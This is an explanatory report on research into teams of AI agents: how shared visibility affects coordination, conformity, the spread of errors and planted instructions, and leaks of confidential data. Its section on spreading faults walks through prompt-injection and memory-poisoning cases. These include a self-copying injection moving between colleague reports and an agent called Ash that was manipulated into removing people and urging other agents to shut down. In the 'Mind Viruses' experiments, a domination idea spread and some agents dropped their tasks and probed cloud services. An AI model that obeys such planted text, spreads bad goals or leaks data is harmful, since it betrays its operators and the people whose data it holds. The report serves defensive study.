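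*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an even narrower test, in which some groups received a shared record and others did not. Without the record, agents running on OpenAI's Sol model picked the more productive option 18.5% of the time in one version of the task and never in the other. With it, they picked that option every time, and average completed work rose from 3.67 and 2.00 units, respectively, to 6.00 in both versions. Even so, no group reached full capacity.

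Samway and colleagues found no benefit from giving every agent in their coding teams a tool for messaging the others. Teams running on OpenAI's stronger models, Sol and Terra, did no better with the tool, and teams running on the weaker Luna lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. About 84% of the messages in the Sol teams went to the lead, which already received each worker's results. Workers wrote to each other less than once per task. This is evidence against adding a channel that repeats what people or agents already know. It is weaker evidence about letting workers read each other's findings, because they rarely tried to do so.

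*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) helps to explain why results differ so much. On six tests where every agent could see the whole question, three methods of cooperation did no better than having the agents vote separately with the same computing budget. The agents mostly told each other things they already knew, and confident agents could outvote the one that was right. On another test, the answer was spread across more documents than any single agent could read. Groups that organized the reading did better than their members would have done alone, even when the separate agents were counted as right if any one of them was. Agents in one company are usually closer to the second case, because the payroll agent and the sales agent start with different files.

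The most detailed catalog of failures gives a rough idea of how many better visibility could prevent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures of seven popular systems for running teams of agents into 14 types. According to a summary by Buteau, failures between agents made up 32.3% of the total and faults in the system's design made up 44.2%. An earlier version of the study put these shares at 37% and 42%, according to Agent Communications Vault's *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Access to other agents' work would do little to prevent some of the design faults, such as ignoring the task and not knowing when to stop.

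*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives failure rates of 41% to 87% for these systems, and adds that the agents could not work out what information their colleagues needed. A third of failures is therefore a lot, but it is a share of failures, not of tasks. The systems used models from 2025 or earlier, including the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's game experiment suggests that newer models coordinate quite differently.

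### The cost of reading

People in an organization may spend a long time in meetings before they start work, because agreeing on a direction takes less effort than doing the wrong thing. But Anthropic observes that for agents, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it. An agent can't use the tokens it spends reading a colleague's notes for its own task, and the notes also take up room in its context.

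If *n* agents each write a note of *w* tokens and every agent reads all the others' notes, they read *n*(*n* − 1)*w* tokens in total. In the company with 60 agents, notes of 500 tokens would mean 29,500 tokens of reading for each agent and 1.77 million for the company. If agents read only the notes from their own team of six, the total falls to 150,000. If they read full logs of 20,000 tokens instead of notes, each agent would have to read 1.18 million tokens to keep up with everyone.

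If 59 agents read a 500-token note, they use 29,500 tokens in total. The note saves tokens overall if it keeps just one of them from a dead end that would have used 50,000, but most notes from the payroll team won't save the software team anything. Agents use these tokens only when they read a note, so an open default adds few tokens if they can search well and open only what they need.

Experiments give less favorable results when the tokens agents spend on reading count against their budget. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents could study skills their peers had developed, but doing so drew on the same token budget they used to act. The agents built on each other's skills, but groups that decided for themselves when to learn from peers did no better than independent agents that used the same number of tokens. Messaging also used many tokens in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments.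 One pass through 74 scenarios took about 5.4 billion tokens across all arrangements, and the Opus 5 teams with messages used about 3.4 billion of them.

Agents seem to read their peers' messages more when they expect to gain more from them, though they don't adjust very precisely. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave agents a message board and a limited number of queries for learning on their own. When all the agents had the same task, 46% of Sol agents read their peers' messages when each had 4 queries, 80% when each had 16, and 46% when each had 32. Some agents with 32 queries said they could manage alone. Agents also posted more when their tasks overlapped, which suggests that much of their communication would stay within teams even under an open default.

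Summaries reduce how much agents have to read, but someone has to write them before knowing what readers will need. The 9/11 Commission found the same problem with need-to-know. *Ask on Demand* (2026) warns that a shared memory can lose useful details when work is summarized and can also pass on misleading information. It proposes that an agent instead ask a peer a specific question when the need arises and receive the relevant part of that peer's work. The agent then reads much less, but it has to recognize that it is missing something and identify which peer might have it.

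## When does seeing each other's work make agents' judgments worse?

Organizations often ask several agents the same question to get several opinions. Those opinions are less useful if the agents read each other's answers first, because an agent tends to repeat an answer it has seen, including any mistakes. The harm is greatest when an agent can't check the answer itself. Keeping agents apart solves only part of the problem, because agents that run on the same model make many of the same mistakes anyway.

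### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose five agents review a change to a company's software, and each misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If they judge independently, all five miss it 0.2⁵ of the time, or about 0.03%. If the other four read the first review and copy its verdict, all five miss it 20% of the time. The company sees five approvals in both cases. Testing the reviewers one by one wouldn't expose the difference, because each of them still misses the flaw 20% of the time.

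Even partial copying makes reviewers much more likely to all miss the same flaw. If each of the other four reviewers copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently, all five miss the flaw 2.6% of the time, about 80 times as often as if they had all judged independently.

A standard formula gives the loss for numerical estimates. Suppose *n* agents make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Averaging the estimates then cancels as much random error as averaging this number of independent ones:

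*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten estimates with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent estimates. Adding agents barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Reducing ρ to 0.1 would make the same ten estimates worth 5.3. The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts, but an organization that wants better judgments should usually reduce the correlation before adding agents.

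### Agents that err alike without reading each other

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

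These shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which model that was.

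Copies of one model can be even more alike. In one case, 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name. Anthropic also ran a writing workshop several times, and agents with no guidance on subject matter repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs had no way to copy each other, so changing their permissions would not have made the titles more varied, though using different models or source material might have.

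### Agents that follow each other

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, measured conformity on 3,299 reasoning questions. An agent answered each question alone, and again after six scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer. Across five models, an average of 23.5% of initially correct answers became wrong. The figure rose to 31.3% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds, so a good record made their mistakes more persuasive. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones were generally more independent.

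Newer models also follow each other, though the strongest do so less. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 48 newly generated songs. Each agent chose four songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. With every model, seeing these counts shifted the results away from what agents chose independently, and different songs won in repeated runs. With every model, when the list put popular songs at the top, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later results better than the songs' appeal to agents choosing independently did.

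In an earlier experiment with people, popularity moved back toward independent taste in 15 of 16 groups. Among the agents, this did not happen consistently. The comparison is loose because the people listened to music, while the agents only read lyrics. Still, a company that sorts its agents' shared list of findings by votes would create much the same conditions.

Agents' views can converge even when they don't read each other's work. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran the same 25 agents in groups and alone. The agents began with a spread of positions on contested political questions and restated their views over ten rounds. The variance of their positions fell from 0.573 to 0.324 when they reread only their own earlier text, and to 0.075 when they read everyone's. So about half of the diversity lost when agents read everyone's text would have been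 lost even if they had read only their own.

Limiting each agent to six or seven neighbors gave mixed results, with a final variance of 0.165 in one network and 0.097 in another. In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side, rather than the group meeting in the middle. These results come from small models discussing questions with no correct answer, so the two causes may contribute in quite different proportions when a frontier model reviews code.

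Agents in one organization may be especially prone to following each other. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that agents conform more to wrong answers from members of their own group than to those from outsiders. Agents that share an employer and a team name are probably more like group members than outsiders.

Telling agents to think for themselves is a poor fix for conformity. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compared six methods of reducing conformity on three datasets. Methods that made a model better at resisting peers' wrong answers also made it less likely to accept their correct ones. Models conformed most when they had no independent way to check an answer, so giving a reviewer a test it can run is likely to help more than telling it to think for itself.

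### Facts that never reach the group

Agents also agree too early when each of them holds a fact that the others lack. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favor the wrong choice, but members can find the right one by pooling the facts that each of them alone knows.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes one such task, in which four agents choose where to send evacuees. All of them know that a city across the river has hotels ready, that a town beyond a tunnel has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One agent also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel,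 and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The right answer is the hill, which also has a driveway, but no agent alone knows enough to see that.

Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. It ran 400 episodes with each model. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups running on the other models did so in 17–36%.

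Every agent in these groups was free to share what it knew, but sharing could help only if the agent realized that its own fact mattered and the others believed it over what looked like a consensus. Anthropic compares the result to human discussions, where people don't volunteer facts that only they know, or don't press them once the group has settled on an answer. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of such experiments with people, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. An agent may also privately disagree but publish the majority's answer. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) looked for this by collecting a private and a public answer from each agent.

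Li, Naito and Shirado then worked out where the process fails. The table gives the share of correct decisions on 18 tasks under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with one agent summarizing each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts for two rounds, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

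The agents reasoned well once they had the facts, so these models failed mostly because they didn't share what they knew. Asking agents to share their facts worked much less well than forcing them to. On a smaller set of tasks, GPT-4.1 groups told to share everything were still right only 46.7% of the time. Appointing a dissenter was unreliable, since one adversarial agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

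This supports letting agents read each other's evidence. But the forced disclosure in the table's last row put every fact into every agent's context, while an open default only makes the facts available to agents that look for them. Discussion also helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.

### Judging first and reading afterwards

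One remedy is to have each agent record a verdict before it can open anyone else's. The Delphi method works this way. Forecasters have used it with human experts since the 1960s, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) applies it to agents. Each agent makes an estimate and explains it, a mediator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the agents then revise their estimates.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested a similar procedure on four tasks: estimating the number of disks in a jar, rating research papers, spotting sabotage in agents' logs and forecasting World Cup results. Three small models from different companies answered separately, discussed the question and settled on a joint answer. On all four tasks the joint answer had a lower error than the average of the same agents' first answers, by about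 16% for the disks.

Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking to each other on either of the two tasks where the researchers tried it. The best single model beat the mixed groups on three of the four tasks, but it was not always the same model, so an organization couldn't have known in advance which one to rely on.

Every group in this study judged before it talked, so the results show that reading others' work afterwards can help. The case against reading it first rests on the conformity experiments. The study also gives a reason to keep the first verdicts. In the sabotage task, agents gave a new private rating after the discussion, and 417 of 447 ratings matched the group's agreed number exactly. Three matching verdicts collected at that point are therefore little more evidence than one. Asking for private opinions throughout the discussion doesn't solve this problem.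 When Fadel and colleagues had agents write a private reply in each round, the private views lost half their variance as early as views did in ordinary groups.

After their first verdict, agents also seem to do better when they see each other's evidence than when they see each other's conclusions. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had three copies of a small OpenAI model forecast 250 events from a prediction market. When all three had the same documents and saw each other's forecasts, their disagreement fell by about three quarters in one round. Forecasts improved when the agents exchanged only their reasons and the documents they cited, without probabilities, with the average squared error falling from 0.1815 to 0.1649. Giving each agent some documents of its own made almost no difference on these questions (0.1647), but on a second set of 231 it reduced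 the error from 0.2426 to 0.2212.

Reviewing is the clearest case for having agents judge before they see others' opinions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate the same answers with and without seeing other people's supposed opinions. The opinions shifted different judges' ratings in opposite directions. An answer key helped the judges, raising the share of known-correct answers they rated highly from 73.3% to 97.5%. A reviewing agent should therefore see the work and the specification it has to meet, but see other reviewers' opinions only after submitting its own.

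Votes and forecasts need the same rule when the organization treats agreement as evidence, and so do audits, including those by agents that monitor other agents. An auditor may need to read everything the audited agents did, but it shouldn't start by reading the previous auditor's conclusion. Separate judgments take more effort because every reviewer has to read the work in full.

Hiding reviewers' verdicts from each other until all of them have submitted is a small restriction compared with a closed default. If five of the company's 60 agents review a change, it affects 20 of the 3,540 pairs in which one agent can read another's work, counting each direction separately. It works as long as no other agent passes the verdicts along before all five have submitted.

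Much of what agents do doesn't need such a rule. In the Fermat project, a colleague's bad opinion could waste an agent's time, but the proof checker would still reject a false proof. Agents dividing up work need to know which tasks the others have claimed. And when agents are choosing a file format or a naming scheme, the organization usually wants them to follow the first reasonable suggestion.

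## How do errors and hostile instructions spread between agents that read each other's work?

A mistake or a planted instruction can pass from one agent to another when agents trust each other's notes. How far it spreads depends on how many agents read it and how likely each is to pass it on. Making work visible by default increases the number of readers, but it also gives more agents a chance to notice that something is wrong.

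### From a web page to a colleague's report

Suppose a research agent comparing suppliers opens a web page that contains a prompt injection. The injection is hidden text with instructions for any AI agent that reads it to recommend one supplier and to copy the text into whatever the agent writes next. The research agent follows both instructions and saves its report to the shared workspace, where a purchasing agent opens it before placing an order.

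The purchasing agent might well have ignored the same text on a stranger's website, but in a colleague's report it looks like company business. If the purchasing agent copies the text into its order notes, the instruction also reaches the accounts agents that read those notes, even though none of them opened the web page. Biba's rule would stop the attack before it reached the purchasing agent, because a trusted purchasing agent couldn't read a report by an agent that browses the web.

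Lee and Tiwari (2024) called this kind of self-copying attack "Prompt Infection". An injection can also do harm without copying itself. If the report contains only the false recommendation, the purchasing agent may still order from the wrong supplier. A filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch this, because the report contains none.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes in a system of six agents. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's design reduced this to 4.2%.

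*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes an attack that reached a second agent without the attacker asking for it. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to cause failures in agents that had email, files and shared chat channels. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for a chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server.

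Ash also sent the link to another agent without being told to. The attacker could change the linked document at any time, so checking it once, when the link arrived, would not have been enough.

Other attacks in the same study failed. In one, a researcher asked an agent to post a disguised message that would have told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. The agent decoded the message, recognized it as an attempt to steal data and refused to post it. These case studies show what can happen, but they don't give failure rates.

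### Why shared memory makes a fault last

A prompt injection that exists only in an agent's context disappears when that context is deleted. If the agent has saved it to a shared memory, another agent can read it weeks later, when the web page it came from may no longer exist. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents. They found that the danger depends heavily on which file holds the idea or goal. In one setup, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their contexts, keeping only their files. One file held the agent's standing instructions, which the harness loaded at the start of every session.

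Agents that had stored the text in their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it in another file, mostly because those agents never brought it up. A poisoned note in an archive is therefore less dangerous than a poisoned instruction file that every agent loads. A company can safely let all its agents read a shared instruction file, but should be very careful about which of them can change it.

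In Lee and Tiwari's simulation, the spread of an attack depended partly on how the memory system scored each entry, since agents retrieved high-scoring entries more often. Memory can also spread problems that don't come from outside text. According to *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), every model tested could carry a bad objective from one session to the next through memory after researchers prompted it to be misaligned.

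Cleaning up is difficult too. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once many agents are affected, their operators may have to reset most of them at the same time, because any agents still infected can reinfect the others.

### Ordinary mistakes

Mistakes can spread in the same way without any attacker, as o3's invented contact list did in the AI Village.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced mistakes through a chain of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question with access to that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. The vast majority of uncorrected mistakes began with the planner. This is partly because the planner answered first, so Barrak attributed a mistake to it even when the question was too hard for all three agents.

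The later agents were better at fixing mistakes than Barrak's headline figures suggest. The highest "repair rate" for any model in any role was 10%, but this appears to be a share of all questions, including those the planner had answered correctly. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o's plans were wrong about 40% of the time. When a Claude model and then a Gemini model took over from GPT-4o, 91% of the final answers were right, so they seem to have repaired most of the bad plans. When GPT-4o held all three roles, 77% of the final answers were right.

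In those chains, each agent passed on its work in a fixed format that the system checked. When agents simply passed on their answers, the figures fell to 81% and 57%. The models are old and real work is seldom multiple-choice, but the results suggest that whether a mistake survives depends a lot on which agent reads it next and in what format.

Biased judgments can grow stronger as they pass between agents. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that bias built up in every network layout tested, and that mixing different models did not prevent it. Later agents treated the first agent's reasoning as strong confirmation. In one example, a single neutral-looking sentence started this buildup.

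An ordinary mistake contains no instruction to copy itself, so it may spread less far than a well-designed attack. It is also harder to spot because it contains nothing suspicious, so warning agents about hostile instructions won't help them notice an error such as a wrong exchange rate.

### When a fault dies out and when it takes off

Suppose *k* agents read each agent's work, and each reader repeats a fault with probability *p*. On average, one faulty agent then leads directly to

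*R* = *kp*

more. If *R* is above 1, the fault tends to spread, and if it is below 1, the fault tends to die out. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for diseases. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the threshold differently, saying that an idea tends to spread if each affected agent interacts with more than 1/*p* others, but this is the same condition.

Suppose that in the company with 60 agents, 20 others read each agent's work and *p* is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real company. *R* is then 20 × 0.1 = 2, so one faulty agent leads to two more, those two lead to four, and so on. Growth slows once many readers already have the fault. Lee and Tiwari saw this pattern in their simulated population, where the number of affected agents rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off.

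With these numbers, the fault has about an 18% probability of dying out early by chance. Otherwise it spreads to roughly 50 of the 60 agents, assuming each agent's readers are a random selection of its colleagues and nobody intervenes.

If agents read only their own team's work, *k* is 5 and *R* is 0.5. The expected number of affected agents, including the first, is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − *R*) = 2

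The true number is slightly lower because a team of six soon runs out of new readers. The team boundary also limits the fault to six agents whatever the value of *p*, even if every reader repeats it.

Making agents harder to fool can reduce spread as much as restricting access. If the company reduced *p* from 10% to 1%, *R* would be 0.2 with 20 readers, which is lower than with team-only reading at 10%. But while the company can set *k* directly, *p* differs from one fault to another, and the company won't know its value for a kind of attack or mistake it hasn't seen yet.

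The number of agents with permission to read faulty work is a poor guide to *k*, the number that actually bring it into their contexts. A log of old payroll queries might have two readers, while every agent that writes software might read the company's coding guidelines. An organization with an open default should therefore take the most care over the files that agents read most.

### What one agent can reach

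*R* estimates how far a fault is likely to spread, while the blast radius is the worst case, including agents the fault could reach only through other agents.

An agent that serves two teams can spread faults between them. Suppose one of the six customer-service agents also helps payroll and can read and write in both teams' workspaces. A fault in customer service could previously reach at most six agents, counting the one where it began, and can now reach 12, although the company has added only 12 reading relations to the 300 it had. If the same agent served all ten teams, there would be 408 relations, and a fault anywhere could in principle reach all 60 agents. The company would still be blocking nearly 90% of the relations that an open default allows.

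The shared agent is also a convenient place to stop a fault, because everything that passes between teams goes through it. In another of Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, the infected agent could write to only one member of its team, which could then write to the others. The idea usually failed to get past that one agent, so few of the others adopted it.

The direction of access matters as well. If the shared agent reads both teams' work but writes only to customer service, it can't carry a customer-service fault into payroll, but it could still carry payroll's mistakes and secrets into customer service.

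The number of agents affected is only a rough measure of the blast radius, because an agent that can pay invoices may do more damage than 20 agents that draft emails. It also matters whether the agents share a machine. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that they do in many coding teams, so an attacker who controls one agent already has access to that machine and doesn't need to spread to the others. Hiding the agents' notes from each other would do little to protect such a team.

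A fault can also reach many agents at once without passing between them. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of a code repository that every agent in a company uses. If something in the repository causes agents to misbehave, it can affect all of them. Hiding agents' work from each other by default doesn't prevent this, so an organization also has to control who can change the material that all its agents use.

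### How easily faults spread in experiments

Lee and Tiwari came close to testing visibility directly by comparing agents that saw the full message history with agents that saw only part of it. They found that attacks succeeded about 20% less often with partial histories. That supports limiting what agents can read, but most attacks still succeeded. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be quite different now.

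*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between network layouts. Three agents judged each other's work, and each could pick up the others' preferences for particular ways of reasoning. In a chain, only about 1% of the influence remained after two links, but when each agent was connected to both others, their preferences reinforced each other. An experiment with three agents is weak evidence about larger groups. Liu's measure of whether preferences will build up also exceeds its threshold whenever the agents influence each other at all, because the formula counts each agent's influence on itself as 1.

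The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues are more informative because they resemble real coding work. Six agents shared a computer and a list of programming tasks. The researchers instructed one agent to spread an idea, which it could at first do only by sending messages. They had a language model rewrite the instructions repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best.

Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. A team of agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 took an interest in helping whales and began writing software to translate their calls. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Some of the Gemini agents dropped their tasks and wrote programs to help spread the idea. Seriously dangerous actions were rare. In one of 20 trials,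 agents probed the cloud service behind their computer.

When the researchers had agents meet in pairs, infected agents infected their partners in about half of the meetings. At that rate, an idea can keep spreading if each agent meets more than about two others. But the researchers had optimized the texts for this setting, and the agents they targeted mostly had nothing else to do. Agents with programming tasks spread the ideas less, often because they focused on the work and didn't pass anything on. Most agents in a company have tasks, so they would probably spread such ideas less than the idle agents did.

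Ideas also changed as agents put them into their own words. One text about American dominance became a note about the type of computer the agents were running on. The texts that survived best included instructions to copy them word for word, and exact copies are easier for a conventional program to detect.

A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. It still worked when the researchers tried to develop texts to overcome it, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their instructions. The attacks also failed on a small imitation of a social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. They worked there only when a malicious program overwrote the agents' instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They expect it to grow as companies use more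 specialized agents, because an attacker may then have to go through several agents to reach one with valuable permissions.

Some influences leave nothing obvious for a warning or a filter to catch. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested one such influence in *Thought Virus*, using the fact that a model can associate a number with an unrelated idea. For example, telling one small model to favor the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favorite animal. The researchers gave such an instruction to the first of six agents, each of which talked only to its neighbors. Later agents also named lions more often, even though the researchers had excluded the few conversations that mentioned lions. With other numbers, they found signs that the same method could make later agents less truthful.

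The effect weakened at each step and depended on all the agents running on the same model. The link between a number and an idea differs from model to model, so a team that mixes models would probably be harder to influence this way. The models tested had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show that the method would work on the much larger models that companies use as agents.

Bad behavior may also spread by example. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI agents reasoned that they should continue an attack because their peers were doing so. The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that it's unclear how much difference this made, because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

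### Whether more readers catch more faults

The best argument for letting agents read widely, despite the risk of spreading errors and hostile instructions, is that an agent that can read several colleagues' work may notice when their reports disagree. An isolated agent that receives one false report has nothing to compare it with. Anthropic has published an experiment relevant to this argument.

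In one experiment, a "listener" agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Newer models were generally better at working out which scouts to trust. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

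The strongest model in the test could make good use of conflicting reports, but weaker ones often failed to. Access to several sources helps only if an agent compares them and acts on what it finds. Anthropic concludes that all its models understand in the abstract that sources can have their own motives, but don't reliably apply that understanding unless prompted.

More readers do improve the chance that somebody notices a fault. If each reader has a 5% chance of spotting it, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 23% with 5 readers and 64% with 20. These figures are also illustrative, and are too high for agents that run on the same model and tend to miss the same things. With 20 readers and *p* at 0.1, the company can expect two more faulty agents, and has a 64% chance of a warning, by the time that first group has finished reading.

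A warning still has to reach the agents that have already repeated the error, and those agents have to act on it. The agents searching for o3's contact list failed to act on the warning.

Two cases from *Agents of Chaos* show how agents can help or mislead each other when they share information. In the first, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug recognized the request as part of a pattern and warned Mira, which said it would stop complying. Without these summaries, Mira would probably not have known about the pattern. However, Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

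In the second case, Doug and Mira each received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said the owner's chat account had been stolen. They correctly rejected it and congratulated each other on catching it. But they had checked the claim by asking that same chat account, which would have been useless if a thief had controlled it. Neither agent pointed this out, and their agreement made the check seem more reliable than it was.

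Anthropic notes that making agents more suspicious of all other agents would also make them more likely to dismiss the one that has a decisive fact. Giving agents access to the original evidence is more promising, because they can check a surprising claim without deciding how far to trust the agent that made it.

Comparing reports also works only if the reports are independent. If the honest scouts in Anthropic's experiment had read the liar's report first and repeated it, the listener would have received four matching reports and had no reason to doubt any of them.

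## What confidential information leaks when agents share their work?

Agents leak confidential information mostly during ordinary work, by passing on more than the next agent needs. In one large test, far more of this information appeared in their messages and shared memory than in their final answers. Keeping agents apart reduces these leaks but also leaves agents without facts they need. Legal rules on data protection and finance restrict access to some information, even within one organization.

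### Three ways information gets out

An agent that works for someone with wide access can leave confidential information where other people's agents will find it. Suppose the head of personnel asks an agent to arrange cover for staff on long-term leave. The agent saves its notes in the shared workspace, and they mention that Dana, a salesperson, is having cancer treatment. A week later, a sales manager asks another agent who can take over one of Dana's clients. That agent searches for Dana's name, finds the notes and includes the diagnosis in its answer.

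Reid and colleagues call this context leakage. They say it happens partly because developers train most models to talk to one user at a time. An agent that serves several people has no reliable way to keep track of who may know what. Free-form notes add to the problem because an agent reading them can't tell which details the writer meant to pass on.

An agent can also get confidential information by asking another agent for it. The sales agents can't open salary files, but the personnel agents can. If a sales agent writes that it needs Dana's salary to work out a commission, a personnel agent may look it up and reply. Security researchers call the personnel agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Reid and colleagues say language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question whether the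 sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. In a variant, an agent launches a new agent with permissions that the first one lacks.

A closed default doesn't prevent this, because the sales agent never opens a file. The personnel agent has to check whether the person behind the request is entitled to the answer. Reid and colleagues recommend repeating that check at every privileged action, much as Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check every access.

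Harmless facts can also become sensitive when one reader combines them. Suppose the support team has a request to close the account of an employee called Omar on March 31. The sales team has a plan to move Omar's clients to a colleague on April 1, and the personnel team has a draft advertisement for a job just like Omar's. An agent that reads all three can infer that the company is about to dismiss Omar, who doesn't know it yet. Each team could reasonably have thought its own record was safe to share.

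*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives a similar example with customers. One agent can match customer numbers to names, another has their purchase records, and a third has their insurance claims. Together, the agents' answers reveal that a customer named John is monitoring himself for a heart condition, though he hasn't been diagnosed with one.

### Why owning the data doesn't settle the matter

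Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, gives a reason to count the sharing of the notes about Dana as a leak, even though the company owns the notes, the workspace and both agents. Under this theory, sharing information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which people first shared it. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it and whom it concerns. Dana told personnel about the cancer to arrange leave. Personnel can properly tell the sales manager when Dana will be back, but not what the treatment is for.

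By this standard, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out, accurate data can still violate someone's privacy if it goes to the wrong recipient or serves the wrong purpose. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) extends the idea to chains of disclosures. In its example, someone confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. The harm counts as "compositional" if every step was legal and necessary for the information to arrive, and the chain as a whole took the information out of its original setting and really affected the person. A reviewer who checks agents' handoffs one at a time could approve every step of such a chain.

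Contextual integrity is harder to apply than a list of secret files because people disagree about the norms for sharing information. In *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked the labels given to workplace information. They agreed with 86.5% of the labels for whether a task should use a fact, but only 80.6% of the labels for who may see it.

### What leaks in messages and memory

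In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) compared leaks in final answers with leaks in the messages between agents. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive items, such as diagnoses and account numbers, but the task needed only three. Five models each attempted the scenarios once as a single agent and once as a pair, with a coordinator giving work to a second agent.

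| Where at least one unneeded item appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Single agent's final answer | 43.2% |
| Pair's final answer | 27.2% |
| Pair's messages to each other | 68.8% |
| Pair's shared memory | 46.7% |

In 41.7% of the runs, the pair of agents leaked confidential information in its messages or memory but not in its final answer. Anyone who checked only the answers would have missed these leaks. Messages also leaked in 69.3% of the runs without an attack, so attacks were not the main cause.

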